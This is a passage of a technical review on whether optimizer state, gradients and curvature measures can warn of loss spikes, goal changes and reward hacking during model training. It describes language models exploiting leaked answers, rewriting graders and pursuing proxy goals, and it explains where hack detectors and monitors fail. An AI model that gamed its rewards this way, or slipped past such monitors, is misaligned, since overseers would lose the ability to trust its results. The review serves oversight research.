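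Instability in the loss did not always show up in the agent's reward. The offline DQN runs included two agents with similar sharpness curves but very different results. One learned from a trained agent's preferred moves and played badly, while the other learned from data in which 30% of the moves were random and played much better. Sharpness didn't reflect this difference in skill, so it probably wouldn't distinguish two competent players with different goals. Both algorithms learn to predict reward, which makes them more like PPO's critic than its policy.

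*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* analyzes PPO policies that choose continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. It derives, under its assumptions, that sharpness grows roughly as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the random spread of the actions, so halving the spread roughly quadruples sharpness. Policies often become less random as they improve, so sharpness could rise steadily even if the goal never changes.

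High curvature doesn't necessarily mean that training is going badly. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of why networks lose the ability to learn new things, describes an experiment on Atari games that compared two remedies, an optimizer designed to find flat solutions and periodic resets of the network. The resets worked better, even though they left the curvature significantly higher.

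## Predicting loss spikes from optimizer state

Optimizer state can give early warning of one event, the loss spike, which is a sudden jump in training loss that usually subsides, sometimes within a few steps. Researchers have traced many spikes to Adam's second moment, $v$, and can often predict them. Nearly all of this work concerns supervised training and pretraining, where the loss directly measures how well the model performs.

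### An out-of-date average in one layer

In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues studied loss spikes in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The largest had about a billion parameters. The spikes increased with model size, batch size and learning rate, and disappeared when $\beta_2$ was low enough.

The researchers traced the spikes to the patch embedding, the first layer, which turns pieces of an image into vectors. When that layer's gradients suddenly grew after staying small for a long time, its $v$ was out of date and the steps were far too large. They set the alarm threshold at a squared-gradient ratio of 2.3, where the current squared gradients average about five times $v$. They counted a loss spike when the loss rose 3.2 standard deviations above its running mean more than once within ten steps.

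The main text reports that 28 of 30 loss spikes came one to eight steps after an alarm. The appendix reports 27, with 14 of 15 for the largest model and 13 of 15 for a smaller one. Either result is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the researchers estimate that any one spike had about a 1% probability of following an alarm this closely by chance.

However, about four in five alarms were false in the largest model's runs, which produced 76 alarms and only 15 loss spikes. The same ratio computed for a layer in the middle of the network gave no alarm before any of the loss spikes, so a monitor that averaged the ratio over the whole network might have missed them.

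Dividing a layer's learning rate by the ratio whenever the ratio exceeded 1 removed the spikes and gave better final accuracy than gradient clipping.

### Why $v$ keeps falling while gradients rise

Bai and colleagues explain how an out-of-date $v$ produces a spike. Their simplest example is the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, whose curvature is 1 everywhere, so a change in curvature can't cause the spike. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spikes at much lower rates. As $\theta$ approaches the minimum, the gradients shrink, $v$ shrinks after them, and the effective learning rate $\alpha/\sqrt{\hat v}$ rises. The spike comes when this rate reaches about 38, where the preconditioned sharpness crosses its stability limit.

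In a run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the crossing came at epoch 782. The gradients then began to grow, but $v$ went on falling until epoch 845. Rearranging Adam's update rule shows why:

$$v_t - v_{t-1} = (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

As long as the squared gradient is smaller than $v$, $v$ falls, however fast the gradient is growing. A gradient that starts at a thousandth of $\sqrt{v}$ can grow 500-fold without stopping the decline. Over those 63 epochs, $\sqrt{v}$ shrank by about 0.5% per epoch, or 27% in total. That would have raised the effective learning rate from 38 to about 52, when stability required it to fall. In a comparison run with $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ followed the gradients closely, and the loss only oscillated.

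The same equation implies that an alarm based on the squared-gradient ratio would have come too late in this example. The ratio stays below 1 until $v$ starts to rise, so a threshold of 2.3 would not have been reached for more than 60 epochs after the crossing. The ratio suits cases like the CLIP models, where one layer's gradients jump abruptly.

Bai and colleagues divide the life of a spike into five stages:

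| Stage | Second moment $v$ | Preconditioned sharpness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable decrease | No abnormality | Below the limit | Falls |
| 2. Decay of $v$ | Falls as gradients shrink in some layers | Rises towards the limit | Still falls |
| 3. Onset | Still falls, although gradients are growing | Above the limit | Starts to rise |
| 4. Growth of $v$ | Rises, because gradients are now large | Falls back towards the limit | Near its peak |
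| 5. Recovery | Large enough to keep steps small | Below the limit | Falls again |

For the quadratic loss without momentum, they proved that all five stages occur, under mild conditions on the starting point and $\beta_2$. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\alpha/\sqrt{v}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. When $\sqrt{v}$ has fallen to $\alpha/2$, the multiplier is −1, so $\theta$ changes sign at every step but stays the same size. At $\alpha/3$ the multiplier is −2, so $\theta$ also doubles in size at every step. They also proved that if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1, the run still becomes unstable at some point under a common type of learning-rate decay schedule.

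### Predicting the step at which the loss rises

In a network with many parameters, preconditioned sharpness can exceed the limit without causing a spike. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the gradient:

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat H$ is the Hessian rescaled by Adam's step sizes. For plain gradient descent, Litman's formula for the change in loss implies that a step raises the loss when the curvature along it exceeds $2/\alpha$. Computing $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ takes one Hessian-vector product.

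In a small network trained to fit a sum of two sine waves, preconditioned sharpness exceeded the limit at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times. It spiked only when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit.

In a second small network, the more reliable measure gave less warning. The spike began at epoch 184, and the loss started falling again at epoch 206. Preconditioned sharpness, the less reliable measure, crossed the limit at epoch 179, five epochs before the spike. The curvature along the gradient crossed just as the spike began, so it gave essentially no warning, as expected from a formula that estimates whether the next step will raise the loss.

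This network also provides good evidence of causation. When the researchers raised $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at epoch 184, which lowered the ceiling on the effective learning rates, the spike didn't happen.

They then trained a transformer with 10 million parameters on synthetic reasoning problems and saw seven spikes. Before each one, $v$ in the embedding layer and some of the attention weights was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step, which is almost exactly $\beta_2$, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. Random variation between batches also briefly pushed the curvature above the limit without causing a spike. To filter out these crossings, they defined a "sustained" predictor as the lowest value of the curvature along the gradient across the previous, current and next steps. This predictor matched all seven spikes.

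The perfect match is partly retrospective. The predictor's value for a given step isn't available until the following step, and the researchers designed the predictor after seeing that brief crossings in this run were harmless. A fair test would fix the rule before applying it to new runs.

Their largest test was a 187-million-parameter language model. Reducing $\beta_2$ from 0.999 made its spikes less frequent. They examined the curvature around one spike, between iterations 14,250 and 14,400, and again found it above the limit. Gradients in some layers shrank beforehand. One spike isn't enough to estimate how often such an alarm would be false.

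### Spikes that $v$ doesn't fully explain

The quadratic example shows the mechanism correctly but is a poor guide to which settings are safe. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (Tang, Chen and Liu, 2026) maps where spikes occur as $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ vary. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, the fitted boundary for the quadratic loss is a $\beta_2$ of about 0.987, above which spikes occur. For a small transformer learning modular division, the boundary is about 0.73. A $\beta_2$ of 0.95, common in reinforcement learning on language models, would therefore be safe for the quadratic loss but not for the transformer. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss surface, which rises more steeply than a quadratic at the distance of a typical update.

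Spikes persist at 0.95 in very large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, counts 376 spike episodes in the pretraining of a 375-billion-parameter model, including those on branches of the run that the developers later discarded. The developers tested whether the gradient norm gave any warning and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. In those steps, each one-standard-deviation increase in the log of the gradient norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.8 to 1.9. The developers don't treat this as an independent warning, because the rise may already be part of the spike.

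In other cases, $v$ amplifies a problem that starts elsewhere. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that rounding errors in the loss calculation set off recurring spikes late in training. At standard precision, some gradients were rounded to zero and then suddenly reappeared, and Adam's out-of-date averages made the resulting update more than 40 times its usual size. Calculating the loss at higher precision eliminated the spikes.

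Resetting the averages doesn't always prevent further spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring earlier optimizer state only delayed the next one. Adding learnable scale factors to the normalization layers greatly reduced the spikes.

### Why the method doesn't transfer to goals

Spike prediction works because $v$ helps cause the spikes. A small $v$ enlarges the step, and a step that is too large overshoots and raises the loss. Each of these effects can be tested, and raising $\epsilon$, lowering $\beta_2$ or limiting the update can keep a small $v$ from causing a spike.

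Researchers know of no comparable causal chain from the second moment $v$ to a policy's goal. Although $v$ can influence what a network learns next, nothing in Adam's update ties a high or low value to the intended goal or to a proxy. A monitor for goal changes would therefore have to rely on a correlation, which could disappear if the task, model or optimizer settings changed.

Behaviour can also change a lot without a loss spike. In a 3.7-billion-parameter model from the *K2-Horizon* family, scores at one checkpoint fell by about 28 percentage points on a general-knowledge test and about 15 on a set of arithmetic word problems. They recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint, and there was no corresponding spike in training loss. A monitor that predicted loss spikes perfectly would have missed this drop, although it was a change in measured ability rather than in goals.

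In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent of a loss spike is a collapse in reward, because the loss may not reflect how well the policy is doing. At the first update on a fresh GRPO batch, for example, the advantages in each group average zero, so the loss is zero apart from any penalty terms. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) identifies an early warning of training collapse in tokens with negative advantages whose probability has dropped sharply since the policy sampled them. This signal comes from the policy's outputs, not from Adam's averages. Even an accurate collapse detector would miss most reward hacking, because a policy that learns to hack its reward normally earns more of it.

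### Do spikes mark moves between basins?

Bai and colleagues propose that some loss spikes may mark a move between basins, which are regions of the loss surface where training settles towards different solutions. If two basins corresponded to different goals, a warning of a spike could also be a warning of a change in the policy's goal.

Their supplementary experiments show that such a warning would not reveal whether a model was about to generalize better or worse. They trained a transformer on 1,800 short sequences, tested it on 200 others, and found four kinds of spike. After a "neutral" spike, training and test loss both resumed their decline. After a "benign" one, a high test loss fell rapidly. After a "malignant" one, the test loss stopped improving while the training loss kept falling, and after a "catastrophic" one, neither recovered. The curvature along the gradient exceeded the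 limit in all four cases, so the warning would have been the same.

Liu and colleagues found that each loss spike during training on modular division came with a step up in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. They interpret the spikes as disturbances that let training resume in a different region of the loss surface. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether the spikes in large pretraining runs are escapes from a basin or ordinary crossings of the stability limit.

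Linking loss spikes to goal changes would take several more experiments. Researchers could save a policy before and after a spike and measure the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A region of high loss between them would suggest that they lie in separate basins. Researchers would then test both policies in situations where the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions. If the goal had changed, they could restart from the earlier checkpoint with a larger $\epsilon$ to prevent the spike. If the goal still changed, the spike wasn't necessary for the change. They would also need runs with spikes but no goal change, to measure how often spikes are false alarms.

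Even a positive result would cover only goals that lie in separate basins, and not all goals do. When the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse's training loss is the same for a corner-seeker, the cheese-seeker you get by swapping its two weights, and every point on the line between them. If some other influence on training moved the weights along that line, it would change the mouse's goal without changing the loss.

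## Signals around known changes of strategy

Researchers have also taken measurements around phase changes, in which a network moves quickly from one stable kind of behaviour to another. Some of this work covers small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. A separate study covers an actual change of objective, in a reinforcement-learning agent that first heads for a fixed corner of its world and later for the reward itself.

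### Grokking

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks can generalize long after they have memorized their training data, and called this grokking. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes one run in which a transformer learned addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. The transformer answered its training questions almost perfectly within 300 steps, but took about 7,000 steps to do as well on questions it hadn't seen.

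Waiting to see whether a run will generalize takes a lot of compute, so Notsawo and colleagues looked for signs in the first 400 steps. They trained networks with AdamW at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during those steps. A map of the oscillations across these settings looked similar to a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. This comparison could help someone choose settings, but it doesn't show when a change happens within a run. High learning rates also increased the oscillations without producing generalization.

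### The commutator defect

Later work replaced the loss curve with a measure of curvature. The commutator defect, which Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tracks during training, measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters. From the current weights, the code takes a step on batch A and then a step on batch B, with the second gradient computed at the new weights. It returns to the starting point and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the step lengths at the starting point:

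$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert} \approx \frac{\lVert H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian on each batch. The approximation holds for small steps.

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ equals 2, the loss on batch A is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, the loss on batch B is $\tfrac{3}{2}\theta^2$, and the step size is 0.1. Taking A first moves $\theta$ to 1.9 and then to 1.33. Taking B first moves it to 1.4 and then to 1.36. The end points are 0.03 apart, and the first steps have lengths 0.1 and 0.6, so the defect is $0.03/(0.1 \times 0.6) = 0.5$. If both losses were linear in $\theta$, the order wouldn't matter and the defect would be zero.

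The defect depends on gradient size as well as curvature. Each term in its numerator contains one gradient and its denominator contains two, so if both gradients shrink tenfold while the Hessians stay the same, the defect grows tenfold. Gradients shrink once a network has memorized its training data, and under the usual classification loss, curvature often shrinks with them. The net effect on the defect is hard to predict, so anyone using it should also log the gradient norms.

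Measuring the defect takes four forward and backward passes for each pair of batches, and Xu reports the median of nine pairs. Although AdamW trains the network, the measurement takes plain gradient steps of a fixed size. It doesn't use $m$ or $v$, so a monitor couldn't compute the defect from the optimizer's state.

### Lead times and false alarms

Xu trained a transformer with about 290,000 parameters on six operations modulo 97. With weight decay, it generalized on four of them, including addition and multiplication, but never on $a^2+ab+b^2$ or $a^3+ab$. The rule raised an alarm when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements. In all 12 runs that generalized at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came before test accuracy reached 90%.

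*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) applied the same rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings reports how deeply nested each parenthesis in a string is. For these tasks, generalization meant at least 98% test accuracy in three evaluations in a row.

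| Task | Runs that generalized | Runs with an earlier alarm | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 12 | 12 | 600 to 1,600 |
| SCAN | 12 | 11 | 800 to 112,000 |
| Dyck | 15 | 15 | 200 to 65,000 |

The longest lead times come from the slowest runs. On SCAN, every alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalization came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one run generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. So the alarm is of very little use for predicting when a run will generalize.

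A signal can also come before generalization simply because generalization happens late. A timer set to go off at step 1,000, regardless of the readings, would have come before generalization in all 27 SCAN and Dyck runs that generalized, while the defect came before it in 26.

Xu fits the SCAN lead times with a power law, $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the step at which the network generalizes. Because the exponent is above 1, the lead time appears to grow faster than the training time. That can't continue indefinitely, because the alarm would eventually have to come before training starts. The formula already gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps for the run that took 115,000 steps.

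Lead times also depend on how the change is dated, as they did for reward hacking. The alarm came at step 200 in three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001. It preceded sustained 98% accuracy by 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps, and the first evaluation at 95% by 400, 1,200 and 800. Measurements were taken every 100 steps, so step 200 was the third measurement at the latest, and the alarm fell inside the window used to set its baseline.

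A more serious problem is that the defect also grows in runs that never generalize. On the two operations that the network failed to learn, it rose to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold threshold. It eventually rose more than 500-fold in every run that generalized, so the final values separate the two groups perfectly. But the curves overlap early in training, when a warning would be useful. Xu also found comparable growth when training on the four learnable operations without weight decay, and those runs didn't generalize. Xu concludes that growth in the defect is necessary but not sufficient for grokking, and that it indicates that the loss landscape is reorganizing but not whether generalization will follow.

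The SCAN and Dyck paper reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this only means the controls never generalized. Calculating a false-positive rate would require counting how many of the controls raised the alarm.

Deliberately raising the defect has no consistent effect either. In modular arithmetic, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights in the direction that the defect measures, and all 27 runs generalized at about the usual time. On Dyck, a single push cut the time to generalization from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, but on SCAN it prevented generalization within the training budget. So the defect lacks the clear causal role that $v$ has in loss spikes.

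### Readings from the weights and updates

Some other signals came before generalization on one task and after it on another. Xu measured how much of the weights' movement since the start of training lay along a single direction. This share began to fall before the network generalized on Dyck, but was still rising after it generalized on SCAN. One singular value of the attention matrices came to dominate before generalization in modular arithmetic, but only afterwards on SCAN and Dyck. A monitor that used either signal as a precursor would have been wrong about at least one task.

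Weight updates give a more consistent signal and are closer to the optimizer's state. Xu arranged ten successive updates as the rows of a matrix and computed the gap between its second and third squared singular values. A large gap means that the weights moved much more along the second most important direction than along the third. In all 12 modular arithmetic runs, the gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 111 before the model generalized.

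Only one of 12 control runs showed a decline, and that run unexpectedly generalized at step 41,700, which suggests that the reading follows generalization. But unlike the other runs, the controls had no weight decay, and weight decay by itself changes how weights move. A better control would be runs on the two operations the network failed to learn even with weight decay.

### How the optimizer shapes the path

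The shape of the training path also depends on the optimizer. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) studied a language model with 51 million parameters that was trained to predict children's stories and do a small memory task. At step 4,000, Xu doubled the weight of the memory task in the loss, so the timing of this change in the training objective is known exactly.

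The weights' main direction of movement before step 4,000 was about 71 degrees away from their main direction afterwards. The turn began before the objective changed, so the new objective can't account for all of it. The cosine between the recent direction and the main early direction fell from 0.83 in a window centred on step 1,100 to 0.61 in one centred on step 2,300, which ended before the change. A comparison run that kept the old weighting would show how much the direction turns without a change of objective.

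Single gradients were almost orthogonal to the main direction, with cosines of about 0.01. Updates summed over 200 steps had cosines of 0.15 to 0.32 with that direction during much of early training. The first moment $m$ probably discounts old gradients too quickly to show such a slow drift, so a monitor would have to compare saved weights hundreds of steps apart.

Xu then trained the same model with SGD. Between steps 600 and 2,000, nine directions captured 95% of the movement under AdamW, while one was enough under SGD with momentum. But the SGD run had also learned far less, reaching a validation loss of 5.10 against AdamW's 1.59. At similar losses, the difference was smaller, with two or three directions for AdamW and one for SGD. That comparison is also imperfect, because the SGD run had nearly stopped moving by then.

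The decay rate $\beta_2$ had a smaller effect. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.80 reduced the share of movement along the main direction from 68.8% to 63.8%. An alarm based on the shape of the path would therefore need recalibrating for each optimizer, and possibly for each choice of settings.

All of these experiments used supervised training, where the correct answers stay fixed and the policy doesn't generate its own data.

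### The local learning coefficient

The reinforcement-learning evidence comes from Elliott and colleagues, who measured the local learning coefficient (LLC) as an agent changed strategy. They start from regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the policy's own:

$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$$

The LLC describes how easily the weights around a solution can change without increasing regret. To estimate it at weights $w^*$, the researchers run a random walk that starts at $w^*$ and favours nearby weights with low regret. They then compute

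$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[G(w)] - G(w^*)\right)$$

where the expectation is the average regret along the walk and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the walk avoids regret. The true LLC is the value this approaches as $n\beta$ grows and the neighbourhood shrinks.

Simple one-parameter cases show how the LLC differs from sharpness:

| Regret near the minimum | Sharpness | LLC |
|---|---|---|
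| $w^2$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| $100w^2$ | 200 | 0.5 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Doesn't depend on $w$ | 0 | 0 |

Making the valley a hundred times steeper changes the sharpness but not the LLC, because a stronger pull keeps the random walk closer to the minimum. Contributions from independent directions add, so if the loss rises quadratically in 100 parameters and is flat in the rest, the LLC is 50. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that much of the network can vary with little effect on the loss.

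The theory concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it after each attempt. After $n$ attempts, it prefers the region with the lowest value of

$$F_n \approx nG_n + \lambda\log n$$

where $G_n$ is the regret estimated from those attempts. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term. With few attempts, a simple policy can therefore beat a better but more complex one, and with enough attempts the better policy wins. The preference switches at the $n^*$ that solves

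$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in LLC}}{\text{difference in regret}}$$

If the better policy has an LLC 200 higher and regret 0.1 lower, the idealized learner switches to it after about 20,000 attempts. Elliott and colleagues predicted that in ordinary deep reinforcement learning, regret would also fall in sudden steps, with the LLC rising at each one. They haven't proved that gradient training follows the idealized learner, and they treat the prediction as a hypothesis to test.

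### The agent that left the corner

The test used a grid of 11 by 11 open squares containing a mouse and a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, discounted by 1–3% (depending on the run) for each additional step. In a fraction $\alpha$ of levels the cheese is placed on a random square, and in the rest it sits in the top-left corner. As in CoinRun, an agent can therefore earn reward by going to a fixed place. If $\alpha$ is zero, the agent learns to go to the corner wherever the cheese is.

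At intermediate values of $\alpha$, training usually passed through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random, ignoring the cheese. It then took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could compute the policy's exact action probabilities in all of them. They labelled a checkpoint as belonging to a phase if its distance from that phase's ideal behaviour was less than 15% of the maximum possible. The labels depend only on behaviour, so comparing them with the LLC isn't circular. Any cutoff between 12% and 16% gave similar results, but above 16% the second phase appeared to begin too early.

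For the main measurements, they trained 25 agents with $\alpha = 0.6$ and a discount of 2% per step, because runs with these settings showed both transitions most often. All three phases appeared in 23 of the 25 runs.

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left at random | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| 2 | To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.17 | 47.04 |
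| 3 | Straight to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

At each transition, regret fell rapidly and the LLC rose rapidly, as predicted. The relationship between the two was clearly nonlinear, so the LLC wasn't just regret on a different scale. The total size of the weights, which is much easier to compute, rose steadily without steps.

The theory predicts the order of the phases much better than their timing. A policy in the second phase misses the cheese in about 42% of levels, so its regret is at least 0.29. With the measured LLCs, the formula for $n^*$ then predicts a switch to the third phase after at most about 6,000 attempts. A single training step used 9,600 parallel environments, so the switch should have come within the first step. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the agent was still heading for the corner after about 2,000 steps.

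### Whether the LLC could serve as an alarm

The last transition is an objective shift in the sense used here. When the cheese isn't on the way to the corner, a second-phase agent goes to the corner and a third-phase agent goes to the cheese. But here the agent moves from the proxy goal to the intended one. An alarm that treated a rising LLC as a sign of trouble would have gone off just as the agent learned what its designers wanted, and stopping the run then would have left it seeking the corner.

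The LLC also rose more than fourfold at the first transition, when the agent mostly became better at reaching the corner. In levels where the corner and the cheese call for different routes, the agent favoured the corner both before and after this transition. A rise in the LLC therefore doesn't show whether the agent has changed its goal or become more skilled.

In the second half of the third phase, the LLC gradually fell while behaviour stayed the same. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to training finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The LLC can therefore move in either direction without a change in objective.

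The experiment also did not show that the LLC gives advance warning of a transition. The researchers labelled the phases from behaviour, then estimated the LLC at six checkpoints within each phase. This can show that the LLC differs between phases and rises around the transitions, but measuring how early a warning comes would require closely spaced estimates just before each transition and an alarm rule fixed in advance.

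Closely spaced estimates would take a lot of compute. One estimate took about five GPU-hours, and a complete training run took about three. Eighteen estimates for one run therefore took about 90 GPU-hours, about thirty times as much compute as the training.

An alarm would also have to beat much simpler predictions. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the number of training steps between the first and second phases from $\alpha$ and the discount rate, without any readings from the run. Its largest error was 9.1%. The reward curve is also available without extra measurements. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a perfect second-phase policy finds the cheese in about 58% of levels and a perfect third-phase policy finds it in all of them, so the last transition would be obvious from the reward.

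The experiment doesn't directly test Adam's running averages either. Elliott and colleagues often describe the training as SGD, but their list of settings specifies Adam with a constant learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. They don't report $m$, $v$ or any reading computed from them. Repeating the runs with those readings logged would take comparatively few resources and would show whether they change at a known objective shift.

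The most promising result for detecting hidden goals comes from an additional check, in which the researchers took agents trained on mixed levels and estimated their LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Corner-seekers and cheese-seekers both have zero regret on these levels, so reward can't distinguish them. The change from the second phase to the third still often appeared as a spike in the LLC or a sudden change in its slope, although the estimates were much noisier than on the mixed levels, both within and between runs.

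This may work because finding the cheese takes more complex computation than heading for a fixed corner. But in the two-weight mouse example, swapping the weights turns a corner-seeker into an equally complex cheese-seeker, and the LLC on corner levels would be identical for both. The LLC could therefore help when the proxy is much simpler than the intended goal. Some reward hacks, such as copying a leaked answer, may be simpler than honest work, while others, such as rewriting a grading function without breaking it, may be more complex, so even the direction in which the LLC should move would depend on the hack.

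## Gradients and updates in runs that turn to reward hacking

Several studies have measured the gradients of single responses, the direction in which the weights moved, or the size of the overall gradient while language models were learning to hack their rewards. None tested either of Adam's averages, $m$ or $v$, as a detector, so any conclusion about them must be inferred from these related measurements.

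### Fingerprints of single responses

The most direct attempt to detect hacking from gradients is GRIFT, short for Gradient Fingerprint. Wang, Pham and colleagues developed it partly on the mathematics problems with leaked answers. It starts from a saved checkpoint and a set of the model's responses:

1. Compare each layer's output with the previous layer's, and keep the five layers that change the representation most.
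2. Attach LoRA adapters to those layers and freeze the other weights. For each response, compute the gradient of its negative log-probability with respect to the adapters.
3. Multiply this gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Sort these fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
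5. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with more honest examples becomes the honest one and the other becomes the hacking one. Each response's score depends on its distances from the two centres.

A language model did the inspecting, in place of a human expert. It didn't know which loophole to look for.

GRIFT's two competitors both work with the written reasoning. CoT-Monitor asks another language model whether the reasoning looks like a hack. TRACE, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues introduced, cuts the reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model can already earn the reward after very little reasoning, it has probably taken a shortcut. The table shows F1 scores:

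| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, answers guessed | About 0.80 | About 0.60 | About 0.40 |
| Programming, leaked answers | About 0.80 | About 0.60 | About 0.10 |
| Mathematics, leaked answers, early steps | 0.67 to 0.77 | At most 0.53 | At most 0.43 |

The swapped-hint test supplied the correct labels for the last two tasks, and GPT-5 supplied them for the first.

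On mathematics, GRIFT scored 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10 and 0.67 at step 15, then fell to 0.16 at step 20, when more than 90% of responses were hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the drop to k-means, which tends to produce clusters of similar size and so splits the data badly when one kind of response dominates. They consider this a minor problem because detection matters most early on.

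F1 also depends on how common hacks are. When 92% of responses are hacks, a monitor that flags every response scores 0.96. On the logic questions, GRIFT scored 0.77 at step 25, and by step 30 hacks had reached 78% of responses, where flagging everything would score 0.88. The early mathematics results are more informative because high scores are easy to get when hacks are this common.

A second weakness matters more for an alarm: GRIFT always labels one cluster as hacking, even in a run with no hacks, because k-means is set to find two clusters. Its tests used checkpoints where hacking was present but not yet dominant. To detect an onset, GRIFT would need another rule, such as requiring most of the 16 inspected examples in a cluster to be hacks, and someone would have to measure how often that rule raises an alarm in clean runs.

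Still, the fingerprints were useful for filtering data. A partly hacked mathematics model's true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1% after fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers that GRIFT rated most honest. It reached 35.0% when TRACE chose the answers and 32.0% when they were chosen at random. Of the answers GRIFT kept, 88% passed the swapped-hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

### Why Adam doesn't keep these fingerprints

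GRIFT computes a separate gradient for each response, but Adam receives only the average gradient for the whole batch, which can't be used to cluster the responses.

GRIFT also uses a different gradient from the one Adam receives. GRIFT's gradient shows how to make a response more likely, regardless of its reward, while GRPO multiplies that gradient by the response's advantage. If all eight answers to a question are accepted, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the gradient Adam receives. GRIFT can still fingerprint all eight answers and may identify four of them as hacks.

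GRIFT also discards the size of each gradient, which is most of what $v$ records. The researchers checked whether size alone could separate the two kinds of response:

| Task and step | Mean gradient norm, hacks | Mean gradient norm, honest |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, step 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Logic, step 10 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Mathematics, step 5 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics, step 10 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

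The standard deviations ranged from 0.09 to 0.45, so the groups overlapped heavily. Response length didn't separate them either. The useful information was in the gradient's direction.

Computing that direction for each response is also slow. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an average of 2.8 minutes per response, or 10.2 minutes with adapters on every layer. A monitor could fingerprint a sample of responses at occasional checkpoints, but not every response in a run.

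### The direction in which the weights move

Weight changes are closer to what the optimizer does. Deng, Huang and colleagues compared a clean run with a hacking run in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, again with a leaked-answer loophole.

For each weight matrix, they subtracted the initial weights from the current ones and computed the first left singular vector of the difference, which is the direction in which the accumulated change alters the layer's output most strongly. They then measured the cosine between the vectors at steps 20 and 80.

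In the clean run, the average cosine was about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) for nearly every type of weight matrix. In the hacking run it was about 0.6 (53 degrees), and some layers turned much further, with cosines below 0.1. Using the five strongest directions instead of one gave the same pattern.

This is a real difference between the runs, but it came too late to be a warning. The training reward in the hacking run levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the model had learned to exploit the leak some 30 steps before the measurement at step 80. Even at step 20, where the comparison starts, the model may already have been hacking, since hacks made up 92% of responses by then in the similar run that Wang, Pham and colleagues followed.

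A test for lead time would have to compute the direction every few steps and check whether it turns before the hacked share rises. It would also need clean runs in which the model learns a second legitimate skill partway through. In Xu's language model, the direction turned by a comparable amount, starting before the training objective changed.

### Keeping updates in a trusted direction

Deng, Huang and colleagues also tested whether preventing the turn would prevent the hacking. They first fine-tuned the model briefly on clean data and recorded the main output directions of the resulting weight changes. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each matrix's gradient $G$ with

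$$G_{\text{trusted}} = U \Lambda U^\top G$$

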